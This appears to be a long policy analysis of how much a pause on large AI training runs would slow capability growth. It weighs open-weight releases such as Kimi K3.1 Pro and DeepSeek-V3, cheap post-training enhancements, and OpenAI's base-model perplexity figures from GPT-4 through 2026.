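# How Much a Pause on Large AI Training Runs Would Freeze: Capability Growth on Open Weights Already Released

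## What a pause on large training runs would stop, and what it would leave running

A pause on large training runs is a voluntary or legally binding halt to training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a certain size. Its supporters want time for research into making powerful systems safe and for governments to write rules. Most proposals measure size by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips carry out during training. This measure is attractive because models that took more computation to train have generally been more capable, and because only a handful of companies can pay for the largest runs, so a regulator would have few sites to watch.

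Developers can also improve an AI system without building a new model, by training an existing one further, connecting it to other software, or letting it work longer on each problem. Outsiders can do the same with many models, because companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run such a model, change it and pass it on. A pause on large training runs would not stop any of this work, so how much it would freeze capability growth depends on how much people could improve the models they already have.

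### From pretraining to everyday use

Developers begin a large language model with pretraining. They feed a neural network an enormous body of text and code, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions, reason at length or operate a computer. Researchers measure it by its average prediction error (log-perplexity) and its benchmark scores, often placing a few solved examples before each question to show the model the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) processed 300 billion tokens in pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) puts GPT-3's training at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cites estimates for GPT-4 of around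 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $50 million of computing.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. To build InstructGPT from GPT-3 in 2022, OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 examples of people carrying out instructions. Human judges then compared several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI used those comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the model wrote about 256,000 answers, the reward model scored them, and the training adjusted the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Davidson and colleagues calculate that the fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as pretraining, and the reinforcement learning about 0.2%. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Removing those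 refusals exposes an ability the model already had, so it is not capability growth, which means that the model becomes able to do something new.

When post-training ends, the weights stop changing, but the system around them can still improve. The harness is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and lets it try again after a failure. AutoGPT, a popular program from 2023, had GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, rank them, store them in memory and work through them in a loop, with internet access. Users can also get better answers from the same weights by paying for more inference (running the model), such as a longer chain of reasoning or a hundred attempts at a problem instead of the usual one.

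A limit on large training runs would mainly restrict pretraining. It would cover post-training only if the post-training run were itself very large, or if the rule added its computation to that of the underlying model. It would not affect harnesses or inference. Toolformer, a 2023 research model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other programs, needed about 10¹⁹ FLOP of fine-tuning, roughly one two-millionth of GPT-4's estimated total. That is far below any threshold aimed at frontier models.

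### The 2023 letter and a question from 2026

The plainest version of the proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then only days old. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

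The open letter said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and it urged researchers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, robust and trustworthy, among other things. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the institute published nine days later, added that the institute was not seeking a ban on the use of systems already on the market and that its request concerned a very small pool of actors. In response to the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, the FAQs said that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so the pause could, for example, apply to runs above some threshold.

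That reply replaces a limit on capability with a limit on computation, and the two are equivalent only while capability comes from pretraining. If a laboratory post-trained a base model of GPT-4's size into something much stronger, it would have trained a system more powerful than GPT-4, which the letter asked it not to do, without any run above the threshold. The encouragement to make existing systems more accurate also leaves room for capability to grow, since a model that gets more answers right is, for most purposes, more capable. This is not a serious problem for a six-month pause, which is all the institute asked for, but it matters much more for a moratorium of several years.

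In a forum post of 1 September 2026, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) imagines that the weights of Fable and Astra, the strongest models of Anthropic and OpenAI, become public, or that an open model reaches their level in a year's time. Frontier training then stops or slows heavily. Each team may still spend something like a hundredth of the original training computation per year on updating the weights, and everyone may go on improving harnesses, programming interfaces, company workflows and the efficiency of data centres. Guthmann asks how much this would lower economic growth and the growth of capabilities over one year, five years or longer. The question is well specified, but Guthmann had not seen a good analysis of it and did not attempt one.

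For a model with GPT-4's estimated training compute, one hundredth of the original compute is 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about two thirds of what GPT-3 took in total, and every team could use that much each year. Whether teams could achieve much with it depends on the quality of the available weights and how much low-compute training and better software can improve them.

### The open weights of December 2026

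Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, uses "open weights" for models whose trained weights anyone can download and run, and "open source" for the rarer ones released with their training data and code as well. The weights matter most for a pause, because a fine-tuner doesn't need the original data. Lambert's timeline of key releases runs from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in August 2026. Many of these models have permissive licences that let anyone modify and resell them, such as the MIT licence for DeepSeek and Apache 2.0 for Alibaba's Qwen family. Others come with conditions that Lambert notes are mostly untested in court.

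The strongest open model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, put the model's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with conditions only for big businesses. A company that sells access to the model and earns more than 20 million dollars a year must sign a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name.

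Hardware restricts who can retrain these weights more than the licence does. K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to figures in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. No single consumer machine can realistically hold that. In September, the best open model that ran on one server scored ten index points below the leader, and the best that ran on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). During a pause, therefore, only companies, well-funded laboratories and governments could retrain the best open weights, while hobbyists would work on weaker models.

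Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about three months to nine. The low figure comes from Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measures the time between an open model and the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. Raschka chose the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis because it allows comparison over time. According to the firm's *AI Trends* page, the index is an estimate based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers one underlying ability from results on many different tests. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had come out two days earlier, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only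 public models, so the laboratories may have reached these scores sooner in private.

Other measurements give similar gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. It had earlier estimated three months. Mozilla got about 4.4 months from a rough fit to data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured in human working time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a different Artificial Analysis index, reports that the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and fell to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

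The nine-month figure is a forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, puts the lag of Chinese laboratories at three to six months. It argues that the lag could grow to nine because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers and American developers have hardened their models against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The article also cites an Epoch AI comparison that measured GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but GLM-5.3 is an August model that Kimi K3.1 Pro has since overtaken.

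Raw index scores overstate how much the gap between open and closed models has grown. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models six points behind the leader in April. In August the gap was three points, with Kimi K3 at 60 and Claude Opus 5 at 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November it was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of the growth is real, because the closed laboratories released strong models in the autumn. But K3.1 Pro is an improved K3, so it would not have scored 13 points lower on the same scale. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, adding tests on which the Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes things up.

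Even careful estimates of the lag may understate how far behind open models are. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but generalise poorly to unusual ones, so their scores hide some of the gap. The gap also varies by task. K3 practically tied with OpenAI's best model of the summer on programming tasks in a computer terminal, according to figures that Mozilla collected mostly from the companies themselves, but it trailed clearly on professional knowledge work. In cybersecurity, Moonshot widened the gap on purpose. It took hacking-related data out of K3.1 Pro's training, and the released model solved 81% of an internal set of security problems, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction, Metro Libre reports. Someone else could presumably try to train the model on such data.

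In assessing a pause, the ability of open-weight models matters more than how many months they trail the closed frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, only because time had passed. If a moratorium froze the closed frontier, the lag in days would keep growing while the gap in ability stayed the same or shrank. The weights that anyone can download in December 2026 score about as well as the best public model did at the start of September, and nobody can withdraw a file that others have copied.

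### What can cheap improvements add?

In late 2023, Davidson and colleagues made the first broad attempt to estimate how much techniques applied after pretraining improve a model. They sorted these techniques into five types. The table gives one example of each, with its estimated gain, the one-time training compute it needs as a share of pretraining compute, and the factor by which it multiplies the compute for each use of the model.

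| Type | What it does | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaches the model to call other programs | Toolformer | Over 20 on factual, arithmetic and date questions; none on translation | 0.1% | ×1 |
| Prompting | Changes the text of the request | Chain of thought ("think step by step") | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | ×10 |
| Scaffolding | Organises the work of several copies of the model | LATS, a search-based agent | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About ×80 |
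| Solution choice | Generates many answers and picks one | Verifier | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | ×200 |
| Data | Produces better material for fine-tuning | Orca, a small model that learned from a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | ×1 |

The gains are converted into training computation because the original results are not comparable. Ten points on a maths test and ten on a reading test may represent quite different improvements. To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, researchers measure the performance of a model trained with computation C, then apply the technique and measure again. They estimate C′, the computation that a model without the technique would have needed to reach the improved score. The gain is the ratio C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score on that test as much as five times the training computation would have.

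To build the verifier, researchers at OpenAI had a GPT-3 model attempt 7,500 mathematical word problems and then fine-tuned the same model to judge how likely a given solution was to be right. For each new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions, the verifier rates them, and the system submits the one with the highest rating. With the verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters beat one of 175 billion that had received only ordinary fine-tuning. All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their training computation is proportional to their size, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that the large model used 26 times as much. (175 divided by 6 is 29, but 26 fits the 6.7 billion parameters that they give for a GPT-3 model elsewhere.) The verifier was therefore worth more than a 26-fold increase in training computation. Fine-tuning it took very little computation,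 since 7,500 problems times 100 solutions times about 200 tokens is 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of 300 billion. At inference, however, each answer takes about 200 times as much computation as it did without the verifier.

Most of the techniques scored above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Nearly everything in the survey would have fitted within Guthmann's yearly 1%. The exceptions are Orca, Google's Minerva (a language model given a further 10% of its pretraining computation on cleaned scientific papers) and possibly a method that lets a model look up text in a database, for which the estimate is an upper bound of 3.3%. Davidson and colleagues warned that a government monitoring large pools of chips can find frontier training runs but will miss improvements that need so little computation,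 which far more people can make. They therefore wanted rules on training to extend to post-training and deployment. They also advised developers to test models for dangerous abilities using the best available enhancements, and to leave a safety margin for future ones.

They expected further gains. They thought some tricks, such as taking a majority vote among many answers, would likely help only once, but tools, training data and agent software had room to improve, and bigger models often benefited more than small ones. Orca has a different limit, because learning from a stronger teacher cannot push a model past the strongest teacher there is. A pause that left the closed models on sale would also leave the teachers available, which is another reason the new defences against distillation matter.

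Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They based their estimates on other people's published results, which often supported only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single estimate, though more in the overall picture. Gains depend heavily on the test. The database method gave a gain of 43 on one text collection and almost none on two others. A gain of 5 on one benchmark is also narrower than the benefit of five times the training computation, which tends to help on all tasks. A huge gain can simply mean that extra pretraining does little for the task in question. One formula gave Minerva a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, and the team dismissed figures of that kind as implausible.

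The gains also can't be multiplied together. The team suspected diminishing returns when several techniques are applied to the same task, but had too little data to show it. One of their cases, DeepMind's AlphaCode, hints at this pattern. AlphaCode is a system for programming contests, and its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with one billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, though three of the six steps lowered it slightly. Together, the techniques improved performance about as much as using 6 times the training computation would have, which is no more than a single good technique achieved elsewhere in the survey.

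The first revision came from the survey's appendix. The high estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, a factor of 9, rested on Google's PaLM models, which were trained on too little text for their size, and that makes scaling up look less effective than it is. The team repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic, and the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The method failed on the eighth, a set of algebra problems, because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Prompting still raised the larger model's score there by more than ten points.

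In 2023 post-training meant mostly light additions of the kind in the table. Developers now run reinforcement learning at a scale well outside what the survey's "under 1%" figure covers, and comparing successive releases built on one base model gives better evidence of what it adds. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by putting K3, whose weights it had published in July, through large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields of work, IT之家 reports. On Agent Arena, which estimates from real users' sessions how much better or worse than average a model performs, K3 had scored +0.9% and K3.1 Pro scored +5.1%, over more than 17,500 sessions. The reliability of its shell commands went from 4.5% below average to 7.9% above. Moonshot also replaced some of the network's attention layers, the parts that relate one stretch of text to another, to reduce the computation needed for long documents,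 so the gains may not all come from reinforcement learning. Still, the best open model of December 2026 was built from one that was already public in the summer. Other organisations with enough chips could have started from the same weights, though they would have lacked Moonshot's training tasks and staff.

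## OpenAI from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2: large gains on base models of similar strength

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows a few months of improvement on one base model, while OpenAI's releases from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 cover almost three years. Until recently outsiders could only guess how much of OpenAI's improvement came from better base models, because companies treat their pretraining results as trade secrets. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on shared limits tied to what it measured. The figures bear on what a training pause would have done, because OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the finished products improved a great deal.

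### How OpenAI scores a base model

OpenAI tests its base models on a fixed snapshot of code from its internal codebase, which it kept out of the training data. The model goes through the code token by token and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, averaged over the whole snapshot. A model that predicted every token correctly with complete certainty would score 0.

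Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and it is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91 is a perplexity of about 2.48. The model OpenAI first used to settle open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.14. GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40% (the geometric mean), and the later model gave it about 47%.

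| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation; basis of the original ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Model that began settling open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further large gains expected, kind unknown |

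Seven percentage points may be a larger improvement than it sounds, because some error will always remain. Nobody can predict with certainty what a programmer will call a variable, for example. Pachocki doesn't know how low the error can go, but he expects progress on the measure to look slower as models approach that limit, with each small step bringing a larger gain in ability.

Pachocki's text gives figures for only three models, and the rest appear only in a chart. Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing the chart in his newsletter thezvi, saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, also scored about the same. Improvement picked up with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz calls the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, with a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model.

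### Capability over the same years

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's o3 reached 147.1 in April 2025, GPT-5 reached 150 in August, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 in December. Scores rose 29 points in 33 months, on base models that score nearly the same on OpenAI's own test. Epoch also found that the best score in the industry rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so progress sped up while OpenAI's base models stayed at similar strength.

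Some of the rise comes from spending more computation on each question, as the Pro version of GPT-5.2 does compared with the ordinary one. The index is also a poor guide to which improvements people notice. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows language models closely, wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, at which many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. This is one user's impression, but GPT-5.2 is the last model of the flat stretch, and its base was about as good at predicting code as GPT-4's.

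GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are a second pair with similar bases. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that disappointed many people. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025). GPT-5.5 was still among the leaders in July 2026. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, four points behind OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*.

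### Why reasoning training leaves the score unchanged

The perplexity test scores a base model's prediction of each token without letting the model write out intermediate steps. After "17 × 24 =", for example, the model must predict "408" immediately. A reasoning model can first write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. It predicts each step from the text it has already written, so one hard prediction becomes several easy ones.

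Pretraining gives a model some ability to do this, and Pachocki says GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model to do it well. Reasoning training builds on this ability with reinforcement learning. A program checks the answers, for example to maths exercises or coding tasks with tests, whereas InstructGPT used a reward model. The model learns to break problems down, check its steps and go back after a mistake. This doesn't make it better at guessing the next token of somebody else's code in one go. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of his measure, since chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capability without lowering perplexity.

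He describes post-training as eliciting abilities that pretraining has already put into the model. If that is right, GPT-4's base model had many abilities in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to elicit, and OpenAI spent the next few years learning how. Experiments on a single fixed model are needed to test whether reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities or can also add new ones.

OpenAI also had practical reasons to work on reasoning. Each of its earlier generations had used about a hundred times more pretraining computation than the one before, so continuing the pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have needed at least 200,000 of them. The run would have occupied around half the company's chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve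 customers. According to Transformer, reasoning training offered similar gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5.

### Would a freeze in 2023 have stopped much?

Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The figures support only part of the stronger claim that a pretraining freeze, had governments imposed one when the Future of Life Institute published its letter, would have changed little before the end of 2025. There are several reasons to doubt the rest.

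OpenAI did not spend those years post-training the weights of GPT-4. GPT-4o, released in 2024, used a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A network learns its weights for one particular set of tokens, so a new tokenizer normally means pretraining again. The newer bases were about as strong as the old one on OpenAI's test, but they could still have been more useful if they were smaller. Smaller models cost less to run, and reinforcement learning requires a model to write out an enormous number of attempts. A ban on all new pretraining would have left OpenAI doing its reasoning work on the original GPT-4, probably more slowly and at greater expense.

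A ban only on large runs would have been milder, but it's hard to say by how much. GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, but not necessarily less than GPT-4. If the threshold had been GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some of the base models that look similarly strong on the chart might have been illegal. A ban on base models that predicted text better than GPT-4's would have allowed nearly all of them.

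Large models also helped to train smaller ones. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had finished its large Claude 3.5 Opus but kept it in-house, where it produced training data and helped to score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion, the model it later released as GPT-4.5. So Orion may have contributed to the products that replaced it, even though it hardly appears in the product line. A freeze would have removed that help, but it would also have freed the chips and researchers that went into Orion, and OpenAI might have arrived at reasoning models sooner. Nobody can settle which effect would have been larger.

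Anyone hoping to repeat these gains during a freeze would need much of OpenAI's computing power and expertise. An estimate cited by Transformer put 44% of the company's computing into serving users, which would leave roughly 280,000 chips for training and experiments. Its researchers had also invented much of the method. By October 2025 the cost of reasoning training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining, and Epoch's researchers doubted that it could keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year. The OpenAI record is therefore evidence of what a leading laboratory can do with base models of fixed strength, but much weaker evidence of what a university group could do with a downloaded model.

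The tokenizer change may also have distorted the measurement, because log-perplexity is an average per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to guess, and the score gets worse even if the model predicts the code as well as before. With 5% fewer tokens, a score of 0.91 would become about 0.96, a shift more than half as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. If it didn't, the scores would understate the progress in pretraining.

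The philosopher Toby Ord suspects more generally that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. The snapshot also consists entirely of OpenAI's code, so a base model's improvement at chemistry or Swahili would have little effect on the result. Pachocki calls code a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data contained little of it. He chose the code measurement because it is the one OpenAI relies on most.

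Even after a fairly large correction, post-training would still account for much of the gain. OpenAI built its first reasoning models and its strongest products of 2025 with a method applied after pretraining, and GPT-4.5, its one large attempt to do better through scale, disappointed on release. A freeze in 2023 would probably have made progress slower and more expensive without stopping most of it. The claim that it would have stopped "little" seems too strong, mainly because of the cheaper base models and the large models that served as teachers.

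### Pretraining moves again in 2026

The same chart suggests that a freeze today would have quite a different effect. Log-perplexity fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, almost twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and most of the 0.15 came after GPT-5.2. Pachocki attributes the steep acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

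The most striking gains that followed were in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to the model at 0.76, it began getting solutions, one after another, to questions that some of its staff had long thought about. Scores also rose on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level problems. The best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but no correction could account for such a large difference. OpenAI already had reasoning models in July 2025, and they had solved very few of these problems.

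It is harder to show that better pretraining caused the jump. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but notes that everything tends to improve over time, so a lower score and a new ability can appear together without one causing the other. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers have cautioned that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

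A small experiment by the start-up Magic separates the two causes a little better. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes two base models built with the same recipe, the larger with ten times as much pretraining computation (1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 1.6 × 10²³). The company then gave each a short course of reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested both on 400 private competition problems. The smaller model solved 31% and the larger 72%. Magic measured the amount of reinforcement learning as a share of each model's pretraining, so the larger one may well have received more of it. Still, the result fits Pachocki's view that a better base makes later training more effective.

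The same test also shows how much post-training matters when base models are similar. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra predicts private code and research papers about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and worked solutions to maths problems better. But after each company's post-training, Nemotron solved 27% of the competition problems and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%. Magic suspects that NVIDIA's post-training was weaker.

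Epoch's index shows no sudden break when pretraining revived. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 in February 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September. From GPT-5.2 Pro to Astra that is about 16 points a year, hardly more than the 15 a year that Epoch measured between April 2024 and the end of 2025. Gains from reasoning training may have been getting harder to get, as Epoch's researchers had predicted, with better base models supplying part of the improvement instead. In that case, a freeze at the end of 2025 would have slowed progress in 2026 much more than a freeze in 2023 would have slowed progress in 2024. The index isn't enough to confirm this, because a point near the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of ability as a point lower down.

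A freeze now would stop the larger runs that OpenAI hopes will bring it to between 0.68 and 0.70. It would also hinder the advance that worries Pachocki most. He thinks AI systems could produce a great many new pretraining ideas as soon as 2027, much as they did with mathematical proofs.

A limit on computation might stop only part of that progress, because a good idea can let a small training run match a large one. Magic says its smaller model matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the computation, for roughly half a million dollars. Guthmann's scenario allows each team a hundredth of GPT-4's training computation every year, and Magic's run would fit within that limit. Magic's claims rest on its own tests, and it had not released the model when it made them. If they hold up, a team could train a new base model from scratch during a pause and match one of the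 leading open models of 2026.

### Microsoft's figure and the open base models

Microsoft was the first company to respond to OpenAI with its own score. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its new base model, MAI-2 Base. Scores from different companies normally can't be compared because each has its own test data and tokenizer, but Microsoft has the same tokenizer as OpenAI and used OpenAI's test set with permission. Suleyman described the result as "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*).

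That wording is more modest than what Suleyman told employees on 15 October. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, he said Microsoft had built a stronger base model than GPT-5.6 Sol's with a quarter of the computation. Either way, Microsoft's improvement on GPT-4 is slightly larger than GPT-4's improvement on GPT-3.5. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported that pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. By mid-October Microsoft had finished pretraining and was still working on post-training. A pause starting then would have come too late to prevent the base model, and a rule covering only pretraining would have let Microsoft continue post-training.

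Nobody has published a score for an open base model on OpenAI's test, and outsiders can't produce one because the test consists of OpenAI's private code. Suleyman called Microsoft's access a special case. He suggested that companies will need other test sets and a different unit, bits per byte, which removes the effect of the tokenizer by measuring error per byte of text instead of per token.

Magic used that unit to compare open base models on private code from its own codebase and from other start-ups. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202, Nemotron 3 Ultra 0.203, Kimi K2 0.205 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.206, where lower is again better. The four are almost level, although DeepSeek V4 Pro was pretrained with more than three times as much computation as Kimi K2. Microsoft's figure is not comparable with these even after conversion, because the two tests use different code and some code is easier to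 predict. At four bytes per token, a plausible value for illustration, 0.819 comes to about 0.30 bits per byte, which would make MAI-2 Base look far worse than every open model on Magic's list.

Microsoft's own comparisons point the other way. Exame reports that MAI-2 Base beat the open-weight models Microsoft tested on code, question answering, science and mathematics. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* adds Microsoft's claim that the model's pretraining was 4 to 12 times as FLOP-efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. If the code results carry over to OpenAI's test, the open models Microsoft tried would score somewhat worse than 0.819. They could still be well ahead of GPT-4's 0.91, and so stronger than the base models OpenAI built its products on up to the end of 2025.

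## DeepSeek-V3: a year of stronger releases from one open base model

DeepSeek-V3 offers better evidence than OpenAI's models of how much capability one set of pretrained weights can yield, because OpenAI replaced its base model several times between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, published the weights of both the base model and the finished chatbot, and built its main 2025 releases on that base. It didn't release a new base, V4, until 2026.

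V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. It sends each token through only a few of its specialised parts ("experts"), so it uses about 37 billion parameters per token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, the chips that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Training the model to handle long documents took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At a rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour, the total is $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The usual rule of thumb for pretraining computation is six times the active parameters times the tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

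### Scores across the series

DeepSeek reported scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024 for each release up to V3.1. GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME 2024 is an American high-school mathematics competition. R1 and R1-0528 reason before answering, V3 and V3-0324 answer directly, and V3.1 can do either.

| Model | Released | What DeepSeek changed | Mode | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
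|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Light post-training of the new base | Direct | 59.1% | 39.2% |
| R1 | January 2025 | Large-scale RL for reasoning | Reasoning | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | New post-training | Direct | 68.4% | 59.4% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Further post-training | Reasoning | 81.0% | 91.4% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 839 billion more tokens of pretraining, then new post-training | Direct | 74.9% | 66.3% |
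| V3.1 | August 2025 | As above | Reasoning | 80.1% | 93.1% |

The V3 and R1 scores come from the revised preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the later scores come from DeepSeek's V3.1 model card. Most of the gain in reasoning came by May 2025, five months after the base model's release. V3.1 in its reasoning mode did about as well as R1-0528 on both tests.

V3.1 improved much more at working with tools. It fixed 66.0% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 45.4% for V3-0324 and 44.6% for R1-0528. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 31.3%, compared with 13.3% and 5.7%. These scores can't be compared with those of the first V3 and R1, which DeepSeek tested with a different harness. For example, the January R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, higher than the stronger R1-0528 from May.

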